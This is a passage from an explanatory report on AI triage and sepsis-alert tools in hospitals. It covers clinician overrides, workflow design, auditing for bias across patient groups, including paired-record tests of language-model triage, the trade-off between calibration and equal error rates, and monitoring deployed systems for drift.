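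The table may overstate clinicians' errors, because some patients will have developed sepsis only after the dismissal. It may also understate them, because a clinician who confirms an alert then orders the tests and antibiotics that help the patient meet the definition of sepsis. Henry and colleagues therefore ran a stricter analysis of wrongful dismissals. They included patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert, whose alert a clinician judged within three hours, and who then received antibiotics for at least four days or until they died or moved to another hospital. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these 2,463 alerts, or 29%.

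Clinicians were more likely to dismiss the alert if the patient was younger, lacked some of the key symptoms of sepsis or was severely ill in other ways. This is understandable, but it limits how much the system can help. A patient with a high fever and falling blood pressure will probably get antibiotics even without an alert, whereas a patient without the usual symptoms depends more on the alert.

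Clinicians also dismissed more of these alerts in the evening and at night, and were less likely to judge an alert promptly if their unit had received many in the past day, which fits the alert fatigue described earlier. Emergency department staff and people who had recently used TREWS responded faster and dismissed fewer true cases. This may be because they had more practice with the tool, or because the people who used it most already trusted it.

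The median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter (95% confidence interval 1.66 to 2.00) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when clinicians dismissed it or didn't judge it in time. Henry and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were but couldn't adjust for what the doctor already suspected. A doctor who thinks a patient has sepsis will confirm the alert and order antibiotics quickly, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the alert. Henry and a senior colleague also stood to receive revenue from the company that licensed the system.

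Other sepsis alerts have been received much less well. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023. The commentary attributes much of TREWS's better record to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design it, but notes that the two systems differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. The 13% and 89% figures also aren't directly comparable, because acknowledging an alert is different from judging a patient.

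Interviews suggest why staff may discount a score. In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023), clinicians describe a sepsis alert that forced nurses to acknowledge it and gave a number that was hard to interpret. One said a more accurate model wouldn't change anything, because staff were already unsure how the current one worked. The clinicians also felt the system was competing with them for the final diagnosis.

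Those clinicians wanted explanations, yet explanations did little to protect participants in the Ohio State experiment. These findings are compatible because an explanation may persuade a sceptical doctor to take an alert seriously without helping a trusting nurse see that it is wrong. If acceptance rises after a hospital adds explanations, the hospital still has to find out whether staff are accepting more of the right advice or simply more advice.

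### Overrides of triage tools in use

Nine emergency departments in Shanghai use an AI system that reads a patient's vital signs and main complaint and recommends one of four triage levels. The nurse may accept, question or override the recommendation and remains responsible for the decision. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, surveyed 162 triage nurses who had used the system for at least three months. Nurses had a better opinion of the system if they felt it suited their work, that it explained its recommendations, and that they could use it, question it or report concerns about it without fear of blame.

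The survey measured attitudes and intentions, so it can't show whether nurses overrode the right recommendations. A nurse who intends to use the system often might be good at spotting its errors or might accept nearly everything. A single survey can't establish cause, but the link with fear of blame is still useful to managers, because a nurse who expects trouble for disagreeing has a reason to accept a level that looks wrong.

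Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* describes a nurse named Hart who worried that giving a patient fluids under the standard protocol would be dangerous. The supervising nurse told Hart to follow the protocol anyway, and the patient got a slower infusion only because a doctor nearby stepped in. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for treating severe injuries, clinicians worried that going against an AI recommendation could make colleagues distrust them or get them into legal trouble. One thought junior doctors would find it especially hard. But 12 participants ignored the recommendations, several because they thought the advice lacked nuance.

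Most of the emergency nurses in *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses* say that they check AI results by hand before relying on them. They may, but the participants in Ohio followed the prediction even though the patients' data was on the same screen. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* reports that triage nurses have three to five minutes for each patient, which makes checking hard to fit in. The nurses in that study were vague about their own responsibilities when triage involved AI.

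Dutch out-of-hours clinics have a more formal arrangement. When a patient phones, a nurse picks one of 56 main complaints and enters the answers to a few key questions, and software produces one of five urgency levels. The nurse can overrule it but usually consults a supervising general practitioner first, according to *Call Characteristics of Patients Suspected of Transient Ischemic Attack (TIA) or Stroke*. So a working service can review overrides before they take effect, though it is unclear whether this makes the levels more accurate. The tool was already in wide use when Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2020) noted in *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack* that nobody had validated it against patients' later outcomes.

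### Designing the workflow

Reviewing overrides can catch a ranking error only if somebody has already overridden the ranking. If the system ranks a sick patient too low and the nurse accepts the ranking, there is no override to review. Hospitals also need safeguards that work when nobody overrides the system.

#### Recording the nurse's judgement first

If the nurse chooses a triage level before seeing the system's recommendation, the recommendation can't influence that first choice. The hospital also learns how often the recommendation changes nurses' minds, and in which direction.

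Nurses can record their own predictions on a large scale. epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) summarises a study in which nurses at six Mount Sinai emergency departments predicted at triage whether each patient would need admission. Across 46,912 visits, the nurses' accuracy was 81.6% and an AI model's was 85.4%, and combining the two did no better than the model alone. More than 500 nurses took part, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care*, which describes live use as the next phase. The study was about admission, and it didn't test whether committing to an answer first makes a nurse better at rejecting bad advice about urgency.

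The hospital also needs a rule for when the nurse and the system disagree. The cautious rule is to use the more urgent of the two levels. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are urgent, and that the nurse and the system each rank 20 of those too low and 90 of the other 900 too high. If their errors are unrelated, the rule will rank only 4 urgent patients too low, but it will rank 171 of the others too high. Compared with the nurse alone, it catches 16 more urgent patients and over-triages 81 more people, about five for each additional urgent patient caught. It will catch fewer if the nurse and the system tend to make the same mistakes, as they might if the system learned from nurses' past decisions.

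#### Making it easier to raise a rank than to lower it

A hospital could let nurses raise any rank freely but require a second clinician to agree before they lower one, because a wrongly lowered rank can leave a sick patient without care, while a wrongly raised one usually just makes other people wait somewhat longer. This exact rule appears to be untested. The Dutch clinics come closest, but their custom of consulting a doctor applies to overrides in general, so it may also slow down a nurse who wants to make a case more urgent.

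If a new tool helps mainly by moving stable patients down from level 2, nurses who can move them back up without giving a reason may undo most of its benefit. Nurses at Kaiser Permanente over-triaged adults nearly nine times as often as they under-triaged them. An audit of raised ranks would show whether nurses are undoing the tool's benefit.

A short reason for each override would help the audit. The most useful question is probably what information the nurse had that the system didn't, such as something the ambulance crew said or the fact that the patient couldn't finish a sentence. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, a review of 40 studies by Hong, Crowder and colleagues, identifies AI's inability to take account of non-verbal cues as a major barrier to clinicians' trust. An override based on information the system never had is more likely to be an improvement than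 one based on a different reading of the same vital signs. The form has to be quick to fill in, or nurses will avoid it by accepting the recommendation.

#### Second readers

When an alert warns that a patient may be deteriorating, Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses read the patient's record before anyone goes to the bedside. At Yale New Haven Hospital, a team of nurses with critical-care training gets Rothman Index alerts on mobile phones, checks the record and sees the patient if necessary. The Yale nurses call themselves "a second pair of eyes" in *Examining the Role of AI in Changing the Role of Nurses*. The paper describes how the team works but doesn't report how many errors it catches.

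Both teams start from an alert, so they can correct false alarms but won't see patients whom the score missed. To find those patients, a second reader has to look at some of the people whom the system ranked low. In a department with 20,000 low-ranked visits a year, or about 55 a day, reading one record in five would take about an hour a day at five minutes each. That would leave four in five unread, so it makes sense to read more records from the groups that the system handles badly. The reader should choose a level before seeing the system's, because a reader who has already seen it is open to the same bias as the first nurse.

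Some scores depend more on the nurse's judgment than they appear to. CU Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients* describes CONCERN, an early-warning score based on patterns in nurses' record-keeping, such as measurements at unusual times of day. It rates each patient green, yellow or red every hour. The score can pick up a worry that a nurse hasn't put into words, but a green rating shouldn't reassure a nurse whose own lack of concern produced it. If the nurse then checked the patient less often, the record would contain fewer signs of concern and the rating could stay green.

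#### Repeat assessment

Rechecking patients at intervals can catch errors made by the nurse, the system or both. It works best if the nurse takes new vital signs and chooses an urgency level before looking at the old one. Otherwise the first error can influence the second assessment.

#### Changing what the screen shows

A display can organise the patient's information without making a recommendation. Clinicians in the injury study had fewer concerns about such summaries than about recommendations, though a few pointed out that a summary can also be wrong or incomplete. In the Ohio State experiment, highlighting relevant data without a prediction reduced both the benefit of good AI and the harm from bad AI. A hospital might reasonably accept this trade-off for a tool that is often wrong, but with an accurate tool it would lose much of the benefit.

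Another option is for alerts to prompt clinicians to reconsider a patient instead of giving them a verdict. Stanford Medicine (2024) describes a deterioration model whose alerts prompt the nurse and the doctor to talk about the patient. About 20% of flagged patients in the validation data deteriorated within six to 18 hours, which the hospital considered accurate enough to justify a conversation. One of the clinicians who disliked being challenged by a sepsis score was open to this kind of prompt. "If it simply tells me to think about it", the clinician said, "then I'll just go to think about it." Clinicians seem less likely to blindly accept or resent a request to look again than a finished verdict, but these accounts don't measure this.

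The TREWS icon shows that an alert can get a high response rate without a pop-up. One of the hospitals using TREWS had previously used a rule-based pop-up for sepsis, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. But TREWS also came with training, clinicians who promoted it locally and a different model, so Henry and colleagues' study can't show how much the icon contributed.

### Testing nurses and the system together

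Morey and colleagues argue that hospitals should test people and AI as a team and report the results separately for cases where the AI does well, cases where it does poorly and cases in between. They have an interest in this conclusion because they developed a testing method of this kind, but their data support it. A silent test can't measure how the team performs because nobody sees the AI's advice.

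A hospital can run a small version with records from its silent test. Sixty nurses each choose a triage level for the same 40 patients, but only 30 of the nurses see the system's recommendation. The hospital picks the cases so that the recommendation is wrong for four patients, ranking two too low and two too high. Wrong advice should be this rare because nurses who see it in every other case, as the physicians in Pakistan did, may become more suspicious than they would be on an ordinary shift.

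The 30 nurses with advice then have 120 chances to accept a wrong recommendation. If they accept half of them, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, and somewhat more in practice because one nurse's answers tend to resemble each other. The nurses without advice show how often the staff would have ranked the same four patients correctly on their own. If they are right 80% of the time and the nurses with advice are right 50% of the time, the system is causing errors.

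The test also supplies two of the three numbers needed for the override formula, and the silent test supplies the third. Suppose the nurses override 40% of the wrong recommendations and 6% of the right ones. Overriding then reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than 13% of the time. If the silent test found that it was wrong 10% of the time, the nurses would fix 40 errors in every 1,000 patients and create 54. Before restricting overrides, the hospital should check whether the nurses raised or lowered those 54 patients' ranks. If they mostly raised them, the harm is some extra waiting for others, but if they mostly lowered them, a second clinician should approve each reduction.

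## Finding groups of patients who are ranked too low

Suppose a triage tool ranks 860 of 1,000 urgent patients (86%) high enough. Those 860 could include 810 of 900 English speakers (90%) but only 50 of 100 people who need an interpreter (50%). The second group is so small that its missed patients barely change the average. A hospital that looks only at the average won't notice the gap, and people who need an interpreter will keep waiting too long. To find such a group, the hospital has to calculate each group's error rate separately.

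### One threshold, three age groups

Tuttle and colleagues did this for the second Epic Sepsis Model in Boston, where a threshold of 25 caught 62% of sepsis cases overall. The table shows their results by age, with the model judged once per hospitalization. The counts in the fourth to sixth rows are calculated from their percentages.

| | Under 34 | 34–69 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalizations | 7,647 | 16,485 | 7,808 |
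| With sepsis | 54 (0.7%) | 445 (2.7%) | 550 (7.0%) |
| Sensitivity | 35.2% | 58.9% | 67.1% |
| Sepsis cases caught | 19 | 262 | 369 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 35 | 183 | 181 |
| False alerts | about 64 | about 1,420 | about 2,340 |
| Specificity | 99.2% | 91.1% | 67.8% |
| PPV | 22.9% | 15.6% | 13.7% |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The model missed almost two-thirds of the septic patients under 34 and a third of those over 69. But it missed five times as many people in the older group, because sepsis is ten times as common there. Older patients without sepsis had a 32% chance of a false alert, compared with less than 1% for younger ones.

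The model orders patients under 34 well, with an AUROC of 0.87, but few of them score as high as 25. A lower threshold would catch more. It orders patients over 69 less well, so moving the threshold would only exchange missed cases for false alerts. Improving the ordering would take a better model or better data about older patients.

### What to calculate for each group

| Measure | Calculation |
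|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Of the urgent patients, the share ranked high enough |
| Under-triage rate | Of all patients, the share ranked too low |
| Calibration | The number who deteriorated, divided by the number the system predicted |
| Waiting time | Minutes from arrival to a clinician, among patients at the same level |

The under-triage rate can mislead when groups have different shares of urgent patients. If 10 of 1,000 young adults are urgent and the tool misses five, the rate is 0.5%. If 100 of 1,000 older adults are urgent and it misses 20, the rate is 2%. The rate is four times higher for older adults, even though the tool missed half of the urgent young adults and only a fifth of the urgent older ones. The under-triage rate is still useful for estimating how many people are affected.

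If the predicted risks in one group add up to 40 deteriorations and 60 happen, the calibration ratio is 1.5, so the system is underestimating that group's risk. For scores that aren't probabilities, such as Epic's, the check is whether patients with the same score develop sepsis equally often in every group.

Waiting times can reveal a problem that the ranking doesn't explain. If level 2 patients who need an interpreter wait a median of 35 minutes and other level 2 patients wait 20, the hospital should look at how staff call people in, since the tool gave both groups the same level. The comparison should cover the same department at similar hours, and report the longest tenth of waits as well as the median. It should also include people who gave up and left, or it will miss the worst waits.

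### How many patients the audit needs

The sensitivity of 35.2% for patients under 34 is based on only 54 sepsis cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 22% to 48%. The gap of 32 percentage points between this group and the oldest is still too large to be chance, with an interval of about 19 to 45 points.

The results by race are much less certain. Tuttle and colleagues describe the model's performance as similar across racial groups, and it caught 63.1% of sepsis cases among White patients and 59.7% among Black patients. But only 77 hospitalizations of Black patients involved sepsis, and the interval for the difference runs from about 8 points in favour of Black patients to 15 points against them. With results like these, a hospital could report "no significant difference" while the model was missing a much larger share of sepsis cases among its Black patients.

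*External validation of clinical prediction models* repeats a common recommendation to have at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, and preferably more than 250 of each. An audit should meet those minimums in every group. If two groups each have 100 cases and sensitivity is near 60%, the margin of error for the difference in sensitivity is about 14 percentage points. With 250 cases in each, it is about 9. At the rate seen in the 11 weeks of Boston data, collecting 250 sepsis cases among patients under 34 would take about a year.

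A sample that is large enough overall can still include very few patients from small groups. In an example from *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, a sample of 511 patients meets the usual minimum for developing a model of kidney injury, but would include only about 40 Black and 13 Asian patients. A hospital with too few patients in a group can collect data for longer or pool its data with hospitals that use the same version and threshold. Until then, it should publish the wide interval for that group and have clinicians read every missed case in it, which is feasible because there are so few.

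The hospital should also choose the groups beforehand. If it makes 20 independent comparisons and there are no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. Age, sex, race, language and disability are obvious choices. So are a few combinations of these, because a gap may appear only in people who belong to both groups.

### Gaps in nurses' triage

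An AI tool trained on past triage decisions may also learn the gaps in them. The Kaiser Permanente study of 5.3 million adult visits gives a baseline. The rates below come from dividing Sax and colleagues' published counts.

| Group | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.0% | 34.6% |
| Hispanic | 3.3% | 31.0% |
| White | 3.1% | 26.0% |
| Asian | 3.1% | 27.8% |
| Men | 3.7% | 29.7% |
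| Women | 3.0% | 28.3% |
| Aged 18–29 | 3.3% | 41.1% |
| Aged 80 or over | 3.0% | 16.6% |

Nurses over-triaged and under-triaged Black patients more often. The labels may understate the problem, though, because they depend on what doctors did next. If doctors ordered fewer tests for Black patients with the same illness, more of those patients would count as over-triaged. An ill patient who never got a critical intervention might not count as under-triaged.

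After adjusting for other differences between patients and visits, Sax and colleagues found that Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 20.0%) and a 4.6% higher risk of over-triage. Black men had a 41.0% higher risk of under-triage than White women, which a comparison by race or sex alone would have missed. The under-triage estimates compare under-triaged patients only with correctly triaged ones. The same comparison without adjustment would give a gap of about 45% between Black and White patients, so the adjustment accounts for more than half of the gap. The part it accounts for can still harm patients. For example, if a group tends to arrive at hours when triage is worse, adjusting for the hour explains why its patients were ranked too low, but those patients still had to wait.

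Asian, Black and Hispanic children at the same departments were under-triaged more often than White children, and boys more often than girls, according to *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients*.

Adjustment can also uncover a gap. In the study of children's mental and behavioural health visits, Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly equal under-triage rates for Hispanic (8.1%), Black (8.3%) and White children (8.5%). But after adjustment, the odds of under-triage were 1.46 times as high for Hispanic children and 1.28 times as high for Black children as for White children, according to ALiEM, an emergency-medicine education site. Both results can be correct. Suppose one hospital under-triages 5% of White and 7% of Hispanic children, and another under-triages 10% and 14%. If 30% of the White children and 80% of the Hispanic children go to the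 first hospital, the overall rates are 8.5% and 8.4%, even though Hispanic children are under-triaged more often at both hospitals. An audit should therefore report rates for each site as well as the overall rates.

None of these comparisons can prove that nurses would treat two identical patients differently. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026), a conference abstract, notes that unequal access to health care confounds them. For example, people with no regular doctor may come to the emergency department with milder problems, in which case a lower average level would be correct. Giving nurses the same written case with a different patient description avoids this problem, though a written case leaves out much of what happens at a triage desk.

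A hospital can also check whether nurses apply the ESI's own criteria evenly. At question D, nurses are supposed to consider moving a level 3 patient up to level 2 if the patient's vital signs are high-risk. For each group of patients, the hospital can calculate how often nurses moved such patients up. This check doesn't depend on what doctors did later, but it does require accurate vital signs.

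### When the data are biased

Pulse oximeters, which estimate oxygen saturation by shining light through a finger, tend to overestimate it in people with darker skin. Luo and Lu (2026), in *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation*, warn that automated triage can therefore miss low oxygen in these patients. They also cite an analysis of 3.5 million emergency visits in which Black patients received less follow-up than White patients with the same readings, so staff behaviour may add to the device's error.

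An oximeter error of a few percentage points can change a patient's rank. For example, a patient might have a true saturation of 90%, a breathing rate of 20 and otherwise normal vital signs. An accurate reading is below the ESI's limit of 92% and prompts the nurse to consider level 2. It also scores 3 points on NEWS, enough for a medical review. If the oximeter shows 93%, the reading is within the ESI limit and scores 2 points on NEWS, so neither system prompts anyone to act.

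Removing race from the model's inputs wouldn't help, because the model would still use the false oximeter reading. An audit can detect the problem by checking whether patients with the same reading deteriorate more often in one group. It can also compare oximeter readings with blood samples taken within a few minutes of them, though only some patients have those samples, and recorded race is a crude substitute for skin colour.

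The outcome a system learns to predict can also be biased. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes a widely used health care algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were because it used the cost of their care as a stand-in for illness. That cost can also be low because a patient has less access to care. Triage tools that predict resource use or admission carry a similar risk, since both depend on staff decisions. If staff admit one group less readily, the tool will learn to rank its members as less urgent, and a calibration check against admissions will not reveal the error.

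The same score can correspond to different chances of survival in different groups of patients. In 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, many US plans for rationing ventilators proposed using the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which adds up points for the failure of six organ systems. Patients with higher scores would have had lower priority because planners expected them to be less likely to survive. When researchers applied the score to past patients, they found that it overestimated deaths among Black patients compared with White patients. One likely reason is that SOFA gives points for high creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, and long-standing kidney disease is more common among Black Americans. A patient could therefore lose priority because of a chronic condition that was less predictive of whether they would survive the acute illness. A hospital that adopts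 an old severity score for a new purpose can still make the same mistake.

### Changing one detail in a record

Language models allow a more direct test, in which a tester changes only one detail in a patient's record and checks whether the patient's rank changes.

UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which Philip Jarrett and colleagues did this. Using emergency department records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, they paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. Three open-source models chose which patient in each pair should go first, and did much better than chance. The researchers then added a detail to the record of the patient who would deteriorate and had the models choose again.

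*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports the results of the 221,556 comparisons, covering 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department made the models switch away from the right patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatizing wording did more harm than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm.

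The wording results are hard to interpret because some of the paired phrases describe different facts. One pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", and a nurse would want to know which was true. The frequent-visitor result is more worrying because it appeared in every model and at both hospitals. Hospitals can't rely on neutral notes to prevent it, because clinicians often use stigmatizing language without meaning to (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, *Artificial Intolerance*, 2026).

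A detail can also act as a proxy for something the record doesn't mention. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, added favourable and unfavourable versions of 32 details, such as insurance, housing and missed appointments, to 220 emergency records. For three-quarters of the details, GPT-4o mini assigned different average ESI levels depending on the version. Some other details shifted the level in the same direction in both versions.

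The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity, and White patients in the data were more likely than equally urgent Black patients to arrive that way. The model could therefore favour White patients without using race. But ambulance arrival is also real evidence of severity. At Kaiser Permanente, nurses under-triaged 4.1% of patients who came by ambulance and 3.1% of the others, so ignoring how patients arrived could make triage worse. GPT-4o mini is an old model, and several of Zhang's details, such as a hospital discharge within the past two weeks, could be legitimate reasons to change a patient's urgency. A hospital should repeat the method with its own model and let clinicians decide beforehand which details should affect the ranking.

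More recent models have shown large differences by sex in at least one situation. Qi Han Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same case of persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, 30 times for each combination of age and sex. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 96.7% of young men to the emergency room but only 6.7% of young women. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 66.7% and 6.7%. The gap disappeared at age 65. The models tended to diagnose young women with raised pressure around the brain with no visible cause, a condition that mostly affects women of that age. For men, they still considered a brain tumour or other mass. A young woman with these symptoms could also have a mass, and triage has to allow for that, even though the likelier diagnosis may have been reasonable. The study tested only one set of symptoms, so it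 is weak evidence of how large the gap would be for other complaints.

Young and Matthews ran a larger test on 9,346 pairs of records that differed only in the patient's sex and first name. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the two versions different ESI levels in 12.0% of pairs, and the woman got the less urgent level about twice as often as the man. For chest pain, the woman got the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10.

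The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Nemotron-3-Super changed its answer in 43.8% of pairs, and in 63.5% when the researchers removed name, age and sex, which should have made the two records almost identical. Most of those changes were probably random variation between runs. Random changes should disadvantage men and women about equally, so DeepSeek's two-to-one split is better evidence of bias than Nemotron's higher total. A tester should first run identical records twice to measure how often the answer changes at random.

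The same method can be used to study human decisions. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) trained a language model to imitate the triage levels that nurses in Bordeaux had recorded, then swapped the patients' sex. It found consistent differences in the model's triage levels, and again with US records. The researchers caution that this is not yet an audit of bedside care, because the model may not imitate the nurses accurately. Before such an audit, clinicians would have to triage the cases again without knowing the patients' sex.

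### Equal calibration or equal error rates

Once an audit has found a gap, the hospital has to decide what equal treatment would mean. One reasonable definition is equal calibration, where the same predicted risk means the same real risk in every group. Another is equal error rates, where the system misses the same share of ill patients and wrongly flags the same share of well patients in every group. Young and Matthews cite a proof by Alexandra Chouldechova that a system generally can't meet both when the illness is more common in one group.

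A hypothetical score with only two values, high risk and low risk, shows why. The score is perfectly calibrated, so in both groups 20% of high-risk patients and 2% of low-risk patients turn out to be ill. The system flags every patient scored as high risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 100 | 500 |
| Low-risk patients | 900 | 500 |
| Ill patients | 38 | 110 |
| Ill patients flagged | 20 | 100 |
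| Sensitivity | 53% | 91% |
| Well patients flagged | 80 of 962 (8%) | 400 of 890 (45%) |
| PPV | 20% | 20% |

The pattern resembles the one in Boston, though nobody in this example has treated either group unfairly in the sense of calibration. The general relationship is

false-positive rate = sensitivity × (1 − PPV) / PPV × p / (1 − p),

where p is the share of the group that is ill and the false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. If two groups have the same sensitivity and PPV but different values of p, their false-positive rates have to differ. In Boston, p / (1 − p) was almost 11 times as high over age 69 as under 34. Even with equal sensitivity and PPV, well older patients would have been 11 times as likely to get a false alert.

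The argument for equal calibration is that staff should go first to whoever is most at risk. To raise sensitivity in group A to 91%, the team would have to visit about 727 more patients, each with a 2% risk. If the team had no spare time, these visits would replace visits to patients in group B with a 20% risk.

The argument for equal error rates is that a calibrated system can still serve a group badly. The low-risk patients in group A may look alike only because staff measured less about them. With more blood tests or a better history, the score might have picked out the 18 ill patients among those 900. Calibration can't reveal this, because a score that gave every patient in a group the group's average risk would be calibrated but useless for ranking patients within that group. Calibration also failed to reveal the bias in DeepSeek-V3.1, which ranked women lower in the paired records.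 At each level the model assigned, nearly equal shares of men and women were later admitted.

When patients compete for the same team's visits, it is better to use the same risk threshold for every group. A large gap in sensitivity between groups should then prompt a search for missing measurements, biased inputs and illness that staff didn't record. Lowering the threshold for one group before that search would hide the problem in the data and use up visits.

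Separate score thresholds can still be right if the same score means different risks in different groups. In Boston, alerts were correct for 22.9% of flagged patients under 34 and 13.7% of those over 69, which suggests that the threshold may have been stricter for younger patients. PPV can't confirm this, because it averages patients who just reached the threshold of 25 with those far above it. The hospital should compare younger and older patients who scored just above the threshold, for example from 25 to 30. If 15% of the younger ones and 6% of the older ones developed sepsis, the younger group should have a lower threshold. If the rate was 8% in both groups, the single threshold already flagged them at about the same risk.

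Even then, the hospital could offer younger patients a less intensive response. Suppose a lower threshold caught 32 of the 54 septic patients under 34 instead of 19, with a specificity of 95%. It would add 13 true alerts and about 316 false ones, or about 24 false alerts for each extra case caught. Under the example limits given earlier, that is too many for a rapid-response team but about acceptable for a check by the ward nurse.

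## Monitoring a live system and correcting or withdrawing it

A system can pass every test before launch and still get worse in use. Researchers call a change in performance over time "drift". Performance is harder to measure once the system is live than during the silent test, because clinicians act on the alerts and so change the outcomes the hospital would check the system against.

### Where drift comes from

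Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, sort the causes of dataset shift into changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour. In one example of a change in technology, a model that had predicted deaths in intensive care well lost accuracy as soon as the hospital switched its data management software from CareVue to MetaVision, which recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Researchers fixed the problem by changing how they fed data into the model. A routine update to a record system can have the same effect if it redefines a variable.

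A new laboratory test can make a model less accurate even when the data arrive correctly. Older tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, were positive almost only in heart attacks. Newer high-sensitivity tests are also positive in many other conditions, so a model trained on the older tests will overestimate the danger of a positive result.

Clinicians' habits can affect patients' scores because many models treat the ordering of a test as a sign of risk. In an analysis that Finlayson and colleagues cite, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order was more important to a model than the result. If an emergency department adds a lactate test to the standard orders for every older patient with a fever, these patients' scores may rise even though they are no sicker than similar patients were before the change.

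Record-keeping can also change. After Medicare introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately. A model judged against billing codes, as Epic judged its first sepsis model, would probably have seemed to raise fewer false alarms even if its scores had not changed.

Other drift is slow. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and applied to patients from 2017–2019. Out of every 100 newer patients, 11 had sepsis. At a risk threshold of 10%, the model missed about one more of those 11, and wrongly flagged seven more of the other 89, than it would have if it had performed as well as it did on 2008–2010 patients. The test used old records, but a hospital that left a model unchanged for nine years could expect a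 similar decline.

Predicted risks may become inaccurate before the ranking of patients does. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (2026) cites a study of four deployed clinical AI systems in which calibration worsened earlier and more consistently than the ability to rank patients. A hospital that monitors only the AUROC would notice the problem only after the wrong patients had started to cross its threshold.

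Drift can also be hard to tell from chance. The first three months of the live test in Wigan included only 86 deteriorations, so some of the later fall in the PPV of its red alerts could well be due to chance.

### The alert surge of 2020

The best-documented case in a deployed sepsis model comes from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts that the first Epic Sepsis Model generated at a threshold of 6, with at most one alert per patient per day. It aligned the hospitals' data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

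| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of patients with an alert more than doubled within three weeks, partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, leaving fewer healthier patients in their beds. If alerts had stayed at 953 a day while the number of patients fell to 6,634, the share would have been 14%. The rest of the rise, to 21%, came from 410 additional alerts a day, a 43% increase that staff had to handle during the worst weeks of the pandemic up to then.

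Nurses at the University of Michigan reported that the model was alerting too often, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

Nobody measured whether the extra alerts were less accurate. Many of the patients were dangerously ill, and more than a quarter of those in hospital during the first wave died or needed intensive care. But the researchers note that even correct alerts might not have helped, because hospitals had built their response around bacterial sepsis, and the antibiotics used to treat it do little for someone with a virus.

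### When success looks like failure

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 patients, of whom 100 will deteriorate unless staff intervene. The system flags 400 patients, including 60 of those 100. Nobody sees the flags until the system is launched. Staff then treat the flagged patients early and prevent half of the 60 deteriorations.

| | Silent test | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 | 30 |
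| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 40 |
| All deteriorations | 100 | 70 |
| Measured sensitivity | 60% | 43% (30 of 70) |
| Measured PPV | 15% | 7.5% |

The model still finds 60 of the 100 patients who need help. But the 30 whom the staff saved now count as false alarms, so the model's measured sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) both fall, and they fall further as treatment saves more patients. Suppose clinicians had agreed to accept up to nine false alerts for each true one, which requires a PPV of at least 10%. If the measured PPV fell below that, the hospital might switch off a system that had helped prevent 30 deteriorations.

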